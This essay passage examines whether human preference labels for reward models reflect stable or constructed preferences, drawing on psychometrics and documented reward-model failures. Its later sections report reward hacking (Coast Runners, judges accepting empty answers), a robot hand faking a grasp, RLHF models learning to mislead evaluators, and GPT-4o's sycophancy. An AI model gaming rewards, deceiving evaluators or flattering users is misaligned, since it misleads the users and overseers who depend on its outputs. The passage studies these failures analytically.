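If everyone had the same probability of picking their favorite and nobody declared a tie, 68% agreement would mean that probability was 80%. Choices would be far from random, but one label in five would go against the person's usual preference. The difference in agreement between "much better" and "slightly better" pairs could be chance in a sample this small, though it fits the pattern for close pairs elsewhere. The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, where it correctly predicted 73% of people's choices. By the same calculation, a perfect predictor could reach about 85% on such pairs, so people's inconsistency doesn't explain all of the model's errors.

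Labels look most stable when one option is clearly better or when almost any way of judging gives the same answer. In PluriHarms, 89% of annotators gave similar ratings to two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 58% for the reactor prompts. In direct comparisons, strong preferences are probably more stable than slight ones.

The least reliable labels are exact scores for routine exchanges, forced picks between nearly equal responses, and judgments that trade one quality against another when the instructions don't say which matters more. A developer could measure the noise in the first two by repeating the question. For trade-offs, the developer would also have to vary the instructions, since answers could be consistent under each version but differ between versions.

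## Whether agreement between methods shows that a preference exists

An annotator may label consistently but still misread the instructions, so a stricter test is to ask in a different way. Suppose a person picks A over B, later rates A higher, and would also pay more for A. If a mistake in one method doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the others, the simplest explanation is that all three answers depend on something the person already had before being asked.

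Psychologists call agreement between different methods convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, compare it to the agreement between several independent sources that gives a historian confidence in an account. They distinguish it from reliability, which is agreement between measurements made in ways that are as similar as possible.

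### What the inference assumes

Write a person's answer under method $m$ as preference plus bias plus noise again, $v_m = u + b_m + \varepsilon$. If many people answer by two methods, their answers vary together across people by

$$\text{Cov}(v_1, v_2) = \text{Var}(u) + \text{Cov}(u, b_1) + \text{Cov}(u, b_2) + \text{Cov}(b_1, b_2)$$

If the biases are unrelated to the preference and to each other, only $\text{Var}(u)$ remains, so the answers can agree only if people differ in $u$. This assumption removes much of the freedom that made preference and bias inseparable. Adding an amount $f$ to the preference requires subtracting $f$ from both biases, which makes the biases vary together if $f$ differs from person to person.

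An $f$ that is the same for everyone is still possible, because adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change a correlation. Suppose three people's choices favor the safe bet over the long shot by 3, 2 and 1 points, and their prices favor the long shot by 1, 2 and 3 points. Each person's score has shifted 4 points toward the long shot, so the correlation is 1, but all three have reversed their preference. A correlation can therefore show that two methods detect the same differences between people without showing which option any of them prefers.

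### Campbell and Fiske's test

Methods can also share a bias. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike found that ratings of a teacher's intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he considered unreasonably high. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences every rating.

To catch such effects, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Different measures of one trait should correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than measures of different traits taken by different methods. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits taken by the same method. The traits should relate to each other in a similar pattern whichever method is used.

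Few of the studies Campbell and Fiske reviewed met all these conditions. In one from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates and also took a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word test's measure of courtesy. The high correlation between the ratings doesn't establish that courteous children are honest, because the children may mostly have been rating how much they liked each other.

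### Surveys and gambles as measures of risk preference

Researchers have tested agreement between methods especially thoroughly for risk preference, a person's general appetite for risk. It summarizes many rankings, such as preferring $10 for certain to a coin flip for $25. Some researchers ask people how willing they are to take risks, and others ask how often they smoke, gamble or do other risky things. Economists tend to prefer tasks with real money, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

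*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni et al., 2017) compared six such tasks and found that the same people's apparent attitude to risk varied considerably between them. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2019) found the same with four widely used methods.

An overlapping team gave a much larger set of measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used 39 measures in a session that lasted a day, and 109 of the participants returned six months later. The latest meta-analysis draws on 33 long-running studies with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. In it, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, estimate both how reliable the measures are and how well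 they agree:

| Type of measure | Average correlation within the type (Frey) | Correlation after six months (Frey) | Average correlation within the type (Bagaïni) | Reliability (Bagaïni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Reported risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Measures of different types agreed even less. Self-ratings and tasks correlated at 0.06 on average in Frey and colleagues' data, and correlations between types were around 0.1 or lower in the meta-analysis.

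There is some evidence of a stable trait. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, a single score that summarizes what many measures have in common. It accounted for about 19% of the variation in the 39 measures, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 over six months. The factor covered self-ratings and reports of activities such as smoking, but hardly any of the tasks. The evidence would be more convincing if the factor also covered the tasks, since self-ratings and activity reports both depend on what people say about themselves.

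The rest of Campbell and Fiske's test requires other traits for comparison. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) had about 13,000 people rate themselves on traits such as risk tolerance, altruism and trust, and also make choices with real money. People's self-rated risk tolerance correlated more strongly with how much money they gave away than with their choices between risky options. Four of the six self-ratings likewise correlated more strongly with choices about some other trait than with choices about their own, even after a correction for noise, so these four failed one of the test's easier steps.

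### How noise hides agreement

Two methods can measure the same thing and still correlate weakly if one or both are noisy. Statisticians call this attenuation. Let a measure's reliability be the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error, which researchers often estimate by measuring people twice. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

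If two methods have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the true correlation between what they measure is 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.32. Even if both methods measured the same thing, the observed correlation would be only about 0.63. Weak agreement by itself is therefore not evidence that a preference is absent.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate what the correlations would be if the measures were perfectly reliable. With the averages from Frey and colleagues, the correlation between self-ratings and tasks rises from 0.06 to 0.11, and the correlation among tasks from 0.08 to 0.17. With the averages from the meta-analysis, the correlation among tasks rises from 0.20 to 0.80, which would suggest that the tasks measure nearly the same thing, but very unreliably. These are rough calculations, because the averages come from different sets of measures and dividing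 by a low reliability magnifies any error. Frey and colleagues cite advice to make the correction only when reliabilities are at least 0.7.

Bagaïni and colleagues have a better check on whether noise is the main reason for disagreement. If it were, pairs of reliable measures should agree much more than pairs of unreliable ones, but reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs agreed. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment, explained 11.2%, and whether they were of the same type explained 7.5%. Noise probably hides some agreement among the tasks, but it doesn't seem to explain the gap between tasks and surveys.

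A corrected correlation is also weaker evidence of prior preferences than the word "true" suggests. The correction comes from classical test theory, which divides each score into a true score and a random error. Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the Nonexistent*, mentions critics who complain that no interpretation of the true score is both justified and useful. The most modest interpretation is the average score a person would get if they could answer by the same method many times without remembering earlier answers, and even someone who constructs every answer on the spot has such an average.

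### Agreement without a preference

People can make their answers agree by remembering earlier ones, just as students kept their later prices for a noise consistent with their first. Frey and colleagues gave everyone the measures in a fixed order, which could have inflated the correlations between neighboring questionnaires. They reply that the tasks were also next to each other but barely correlated, and that order can't explain why self-ratings were stable over six months.

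This reply is reasonable, but people may draw on the same memories even if they don't remember their earlier answers. Frey and colleagues suggest that people rate their appetite for risk by recalling episodes from their own lives. If someone recalls the same skiing accident while filling in two questionnaires, the results will tend to agree. The accident is real evidence about the person, but the two results are not independent evidence, because both draw on the same memory.

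Response habits are a worse problem. Chapman and colleagues found that people often answered 0, 5 or 10 on the 11-point scale, especially people with lower cognitive ability. Suppose two questions measure nothing about risk, and each score combines a person's lasting habit of giving high or low numbers with an equal amount of noise. The scores will correlate at 0.5. Each question will also have a reliability of 0.5, because the habit persists, so correcting for attenuation raises the correlation to 1. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the two questions agree perfectly about risk. Asking about an unrelated trait on the same scale would expose the error, because those answers would also correlate with the risk answers at 0.5.

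Even when two measures agree for a good reason, one can't always replace the other. Chapman and colleagues construct an example in which a self-rating correlates at 0.9 with a measure based on choices, but the two have opposite correlations (−0.22 and 0.22) with a third quantity, such as income. This can happen because the small part of the self-rating that is unrelated to the choices is strongly related to income. A reward model that agrees closely with people's overall judgments could be wrong about one feature of the responses in the same way.

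### When methods disagree

Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for disagreement between two methods: neither measures the trait, only one does, or there is no single trait to measure. Zhao cites the philosopher Eran Tal, who argues that we often can't tell from the results whether the methods are inaccurate or measure different things.

Some of the disagreement between methods of measuring risk preference comes from the tasks themselves. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2016) used simulations to show that the mechanics of four tasks are enough to produce some disagreement, but the estimates from real participants differed by more than the simulations could explain. Tasks may test arithmetic as well as attitudes to risk, and reports of risky driving depend on whether someone has a car.

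People may also have different risk preferences in different areas of life. Someone can love mountaineering and keep all their savings in the bank, and the meta-analysis suggests that many people are like this, because it found that the area of life was important. These preferences are consistent because they concern different options. It is harder to say that two tasks offer different options when both involve small gambles for money.

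Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct different preferences in different tasks because each task's presentation prompts different thoughts. This would explain why the tasks give conflicting results. It explains less well why people's results on the same task changed over six months, since the presentation was the same both times. To explain that change, one would also have to assume that people's moods or passing thoughts had changed, or accept that the tasks are noisy.

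### Whether good statistics make a good measure

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that its scores correlate with other things as expected, a practice called construct validation. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) examine its use in well-being research in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* They accept its logic that we should trust a measure to the extent that it fits everything else we know. But they object that researchers in practice rely on correlations and neglect theories of what well-being is.

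For example, people's overall evaluations of their lives correlate more strongly with income than their reported feelings do. Their feelings correlate more strongly with other things, such as whether others treated them with respect and whether they had friends to count on. All of these plausibly matter to well-being, so the correlations can't show which measure is better. To decide, we need a view about what makes a life go well.

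Statistics can also lead researchers to leave out what matters. The designers of PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, cut down a long list of English mood words by studying which answers went together. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but not joy, sadness or anxiety. Alexandrova and Haybron accept that the questionnaire may still be useful, but argue that researchers should also ask whether a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures.

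A developer who kept only the questions on which annotators' choices and ratings agreed could make a similar mistake. They might keep questions about grammar and drop questions about kindness, even though users might care more about kindness.

Zhao objects more generally that a measure's success doesn't prove that what it is meant to measure exists. A customer survey can help a company predict its profits even if no customer has a definite amount of satisfaction. Measurement can also change the world to fit the measure. German foresters planted orderly forests that were easier to count, which made their counts accurate. Similarly, a developer who trains annotators until their ratings match their choices may produce the agreement. These are good reasons not to treat usefulness as proof. But if methods agree without anyone having adjusted them to each other, and they share no obvious bias,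 the agreement still needs an explanation, and a preference that people already had is a strong candidate.

### A test for length

Such a test is well suited to finding out whether people want longer answers from a chatbot, because length is easy to vary. A developer could recruit 400 people and write a short and a long answer to each of many questions. Both answers would have the same facts and tone, so that people couldn't prefer the longer one for its extra information. For comparison, the developer would also write pairs of answers that differ only in formality, which has no obvious connection with length.

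Each participant would judge the answers by three methods, in random order. They would choose between two versions side by side, rate single versions on separate days, and use a chatbot for their own work, with buttons to make its answers shorter, longer, more formal or more casual. A month later they would repeat all three with new questions, so that they couldn't repeat their earlier judgments from memory. Before each session, a random third would read a sentence praising thoroughness, another third a sentence praising brevity, and the rest neither.

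Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend taking several measurements of each trait by each method, which lets researchers remove the noise and test Campbell and Fiske's conditions formally. The developer should also record which way each person leans, because correlations don't show this. The main possible results favor different readings:

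| Result | Reading it favors |
|---|---|
| The three methods agree about length as closely as their reliabilities allow, formality doesn't correlate with length, and most people lean the same way each time | People had a preference about length before the test |
| Each method gives stable results, but people favor long answers when rating and short ones when working | People have a different disposition for each method |
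| Results are unstable with a few pairs, but the methods agree once people judge many | People have one preference, and the methods are noisy |
| Scores for length and formality correlate as strongly as different measures of length do | The methods share a response habit |
| People lean toward whatever the opening sentence praised, under every method | People form the preference during the test |

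The developer can check whether noise is hiding agreement by adding pairs and applying a standard formula for longer tests. If 10 pairs give a reliability of 0.5, 40 similar pairs should give 0.8. A true correlation of 0.5 between two such methods would then appear as 0.25 with 10 pairs and 0.40 with 40. With 400 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.05, so a correlation that stayed near zero with 40 pairs would be strong evidence against hidden agreement.

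The last row of the table is the least decisive, because the opening sentence, like an anchor, could have biased answers about a preference that people already had. That explanation would be more convincing if the answers of people who read neither sentence were stable after a month and agreed across methods. If those answers were unstable or inconsistent across methods, the developer would have little reason to think that the sentences had distorted a preference.

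The result may also depend on how much the answers differ in length. People might prefer 200 words to 2,000 under every method but have no stable preference between 200 and 300, so the developer should analyze small and large differences separately.

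## Whether known reward-model failures missed stable or constructed preferences

Documented reward-model failures come with less evidence than the length test would supply. Researchers usually report people's judgments of the outputs from only one or two ways of asking, and rarely ask the same people again later. That is enough to classify a failure when no sensible way of asking would change the verdict, or when people approved of something because they were wrong about a fact, but often not when the complaint is about style.

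Steiner, who restated Goodhart's law without a true objective, concluded that in many of the stock examples people had simply mispredicted what an AI system would do. In one of his examples, OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners by rewarding its score. The boat drove in a circle, picking up the same three power-ups while crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. If someone had asked the programmers beforehand, they would have described a boat that finishes quickly, so they had a clear preference but mispredicted what rewarding the score would produce.

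Programmers wrote that reward by hand, whereas a reward model learns from labels. For systems that learn this way, Steiner distinguished three kinds of output: those people would reject if they saw them, those that win approval by hiding something from the labelers, and those people have no consistent way to judge. He thought systems were unlikely to produce the third kind by chance and would do so mainly after developers had patched the training to prevent the first two.

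### Empty answers that win rewards

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a language model on questions with known answers, using another language model as the judge. The judge read the question, a reference answer and the response, and decided whether the response was correct. In one run, the judge kept accepting responses even after they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

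Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty responses, including a single colon and a blank space. They also measured how well the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, using a scale (Cohen's kappa) on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here are three of the judges, all older than today's leading models:

| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary responses | Empty responses accepted |
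|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |

The Qwen judge would easily pass a same-method test on ordinary responses, but it accepted the word "Solution" as the answer to 90.5% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Training selects for responses that score well, so it can produce responses unlike any in the test set.

The failure was also easy to fix. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the Qwen judge's prompt, its average acceptance rate on the arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero. They also trained new judges on 160,000 existing examples plus 20,000 unfinished openings labeled as wrong, and these judges accepted almost no empty responses.

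The human check used ordinary responses, so the claim that people would reject the empty ones is an assumption, though a safe one. Someone who wants to know how many apples are left won't favor a colon over the answer, whether they are choosing, rating or naming a price. They have probably never ranked the two before, but every way of weighing the attributes gives the same result, as it did for the traffic program that cost more and saved no extra lives. The judges therefore failed whether they are measured against the same method, any method one might privilege, or all methods together.

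### Overoptimization against people and against models

The decline is usually more gradual. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing some more heavily than others for a reward model's score. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with ones people had written. The labelers liked the models' summaries more after light training but less after heavier training, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually, its scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

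The reward model learned from comparisons of summaries and then failed to predict further comparisons, so it missed preferences elicited by the same method used to train it. This is true even if the labelers formed every preference on the spot. The failure doesn't show what they would have said if they had rated the summaries or used them instead of comparing them.

Tracing such a curve precisely takes a great many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a large reward model that they called the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always favoring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, used them to pick the best of $n$ responses, and checked how the gold model scored the picks. Its average score followed

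$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen responses are from what the language model ordinarily writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, picking the best of 10 responses gains 0.83 points and picking the best of 148 gains 1.00. Picking the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gains only 0.66.

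The gold model has a complete ranking that doesn't depend on how anyone asks, which people may lack according to the construction view. The curves show how a proxy departs from such a ranking, but they can't show that people have one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also differ from what people intend, and that their experiment doesn't capture this. Neth cites the curves as a more realistic example of proxy failure. The shape of the curves supports this, but the "true utility" that declines in them is the gold model's score.

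Later work has kept the substitute. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how much training data helps. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ limits how far the language model may move from its starting point (it corresponds to $d^2$ above). Data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The formula also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimizing early.

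The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels. But this was random noise around fixed scores, so the result doesn't cover labels that shift with the wording of the question. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful. Researchers with a gold model can find that point afterwards by scoring as many responses as they like. A developer who relies on people has to show them the new outputs and ask again. If different ways of asking give different answers, the point may depend on how the developer asks.

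### Approval that rests on a false belief

One of the oldest examples comes from the work that brought reward models to modern AI systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on non-experts' choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball but instead moved between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

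The reward model seems to have predicted the evaluators' choices well enough, so by the same method it didn't miss their preference. But the evaluators couldn't judge depth from the video. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate. The original reward model had missed the evaluators' preference if the standard is what people choose when they can see where the hand is.

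A strict reading of the agreement standard leaves the real and fake grasps unranked, because people's choices with the lines conflict with their choices without them. This seems too cautious. The evaluators misperceived what they were choosing, which is a reason Bernheim and Rangel would accept for discarding a choice. Without the mistaken choices, any remaining method should favor the real grasp. The better view should be trusted because whether the hand is holding the ball is a matter of fact.

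Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found the same problem in text. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved many more of the wrong outputs:

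| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. One program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and evaluators could easily find its error.

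Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they were almost certainly trying to judge correctly. The standard for each program was a set of tests, 34 on average. For reading questions, the standard was the answer of three to five people who had no time limit. This is a privileged method because they considered the same question with enough time to check the passage.

By the same-method standard, the programming reward did well. It correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as evaluators correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than their verdicts correlated with actual correctness (0.49). Imitating hurried evaluators more faithfully wouldn't have helped. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often.

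Giving labelers more time may not be enough either. The first reading reward relied on judgments from people whose instructions set no time limit, yet training on it made wrong answers more convincing. A developer who gives more weight to unhurried judgments also has to check that they are accurate.

The evaluators had no opinion about these programs before they saw them, so in one sense they constructed each verdict. But each program already had a correct verdict, just as 17 times 24 has a correct answer before anyone works it out. Steiner's explanation fits both this case and the robot hand well, because people knew what they wanted and were wrong about whether they had got it.

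### Padding, lists and jargon

Complaints about style are harder to classify because everyone can see that an answer is long or full of bullet points. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how far reward models and people agree about such features. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions in each pair differed mainly in one feature. For example, one version said that exercise helps with blood pressure, and the other said that it aids "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority.

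Across all features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. However, people could declare a tie, and a pair without a majority for the altered answer counted as a vote against it. A model that favored the altered answer was therefore counted as wrong even if people were indifferent.

Reward models disagreed with people least about lists, on about 15% of pairs. The models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people seem to have done so about as often. Two judges who each picked lists at that rate, regardless of content, would disagree on only 19% of pairs. So most of the agreement comes from both picking lists so often, and it doesn't show that the models can distinguish suitable lists from unsuitable ones. These comparisons also can't support the criticism that reward models overvalue lists. That criticism needs evidence from another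 method, such as testing what readers remember an hour later, and a reason to treat that method as authoritative.

Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Yet when only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The correlation between jargon and people's choices was lower in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon is more noticeable when nothing else differs. If so, people give it a different weight depending on what they are comparing, much as they weighed lives and money differently when choosing and matching.

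A person with fixed tastes could also produce this pattern. Suppose expertise adds 0.7 points to an annotator's score for an answer and jargon subtracts 0.5. In ordinary answers the two often occur together, and when they do, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the technical answer a 55% chance of winning, close to the rate in the training data. When a researcher adds jargon without expertise, that chance falls to 38%. A reward model that learned to reward jargon would then have missed a stable preference. Deciding between these explanations would require having the same people judge both kinds of pairs and separately measuring how expert each answer is.

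Extra length can be padding or added content. Some of the longer answers in the study repeated themselves or added empty phrases, and models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. This padding takes time to read and adds nothing, so it resembles the empty answers. When the extra length adds content, people have to weigh that content against the reading time, and an anchor or the wording of the question could change which answer they pick.

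The summarization experiments contain examples of both stable and constructed preferences that the reward model missed. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the edited and original versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model chose it only 62.6% of the time. The two ways of measuring preference, editing and comparing, mostly agreed here, so many of the reward model's errors on these pairs are probably errors by both measures.

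In the same project, the trained models learned to write longer summaries. When length was controlled for, labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones about five percentage points less often, or around 65% of the time for the larger model. Whether those five points were an improvement or a fault depends on how much brevity people would give up for coverage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* acknowledges that the best length depends on this tradeoff.

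Steiner's explanation covers only part of this. Developers may well have been surprised by how many lists and long answers they got, but their surprise doesn't show that they missed what users want. These ambiguous cases also arose without a patch, in reward models trained in the ordinary way on ordinary preference data. Patches can add to the problem, though. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to disfavor the five features they studied, disagreement with people fell sharply for jargon and vagueness but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists.

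### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

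Before release, standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

By the same method, there is no clear evidence of a miss, because the reward came from user approval and users approved. OpenAI gives no figures on how well the reward predicted their ratings. It called the update a failure mainly because the update fell short of other standards, such as its Model Spec, a set of written principles that discourages sycophancy. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so falling short of it doesn't by itself show that users' preferences went unmet.

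Users' later judgments are another candidate for what the reward missed. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Later judgments deserve more authority if users have learned something in the meantime. Suppose someone shows the chatbot a business plan with a fatal flaw, and it calls the plan brilliant. The user gives a thumbs-up, invests their savings and then discovers the flaw. They approved of the reply because they believed it, just as the evaluators had believed the robot hand was holding the ball. Steiner's explanation fits this case, and the reward missed what the user would have wanted if they had known the facts.

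Now suppose the chatbot points out the flaw but begins by calling the user's question insightful. The user knows this is a pleasantry and enjoys it anyway, so there is no hidden fact for them to discover. They might say yes when asked whether the reply was pleasant, and no when asked whether they want an assistant that does this every time. If so, we would need a further reason to favor one question before using its answer to correct the other.

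The flattery pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues published two months after the rollback provide some evidence. People preferred the more flattering answer about half the time, while language models acting as judges preferred it 75% to 85% of the time. The judges therefore missed people's preferences even when both were measured by the same method. Reward models favored flattery slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs. Choices unrelated to people's would disagree on about 50%, so these reward models had learned little about which flattery people like.

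People's even split is harder to interpret. They may have been indifferent or divided, or they may have liked flattery only in some answers. Each participant judged at most three pairs, too few to show whether anyone had a stable preference. They were also reading flattery meant for somebody else, in response to questions expressing opinions they may not have shared, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o's users received praise for their own ideas and may have judged it very differently.

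Thumbs-up ratings can't show whether a reward model missed stable or constructed preferences, because the button doesn't record whether the user found the reply accurate, useful or merely pleasant. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

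A test like the one for length could help classify the flattery case, provided that the participants had received the flattery themselves and the developer analyzed false praise separately from harmless pleasantries. If users disliked the pleasantries however they were asked, a reward model that favored pleasantries would have missed a stable preference.
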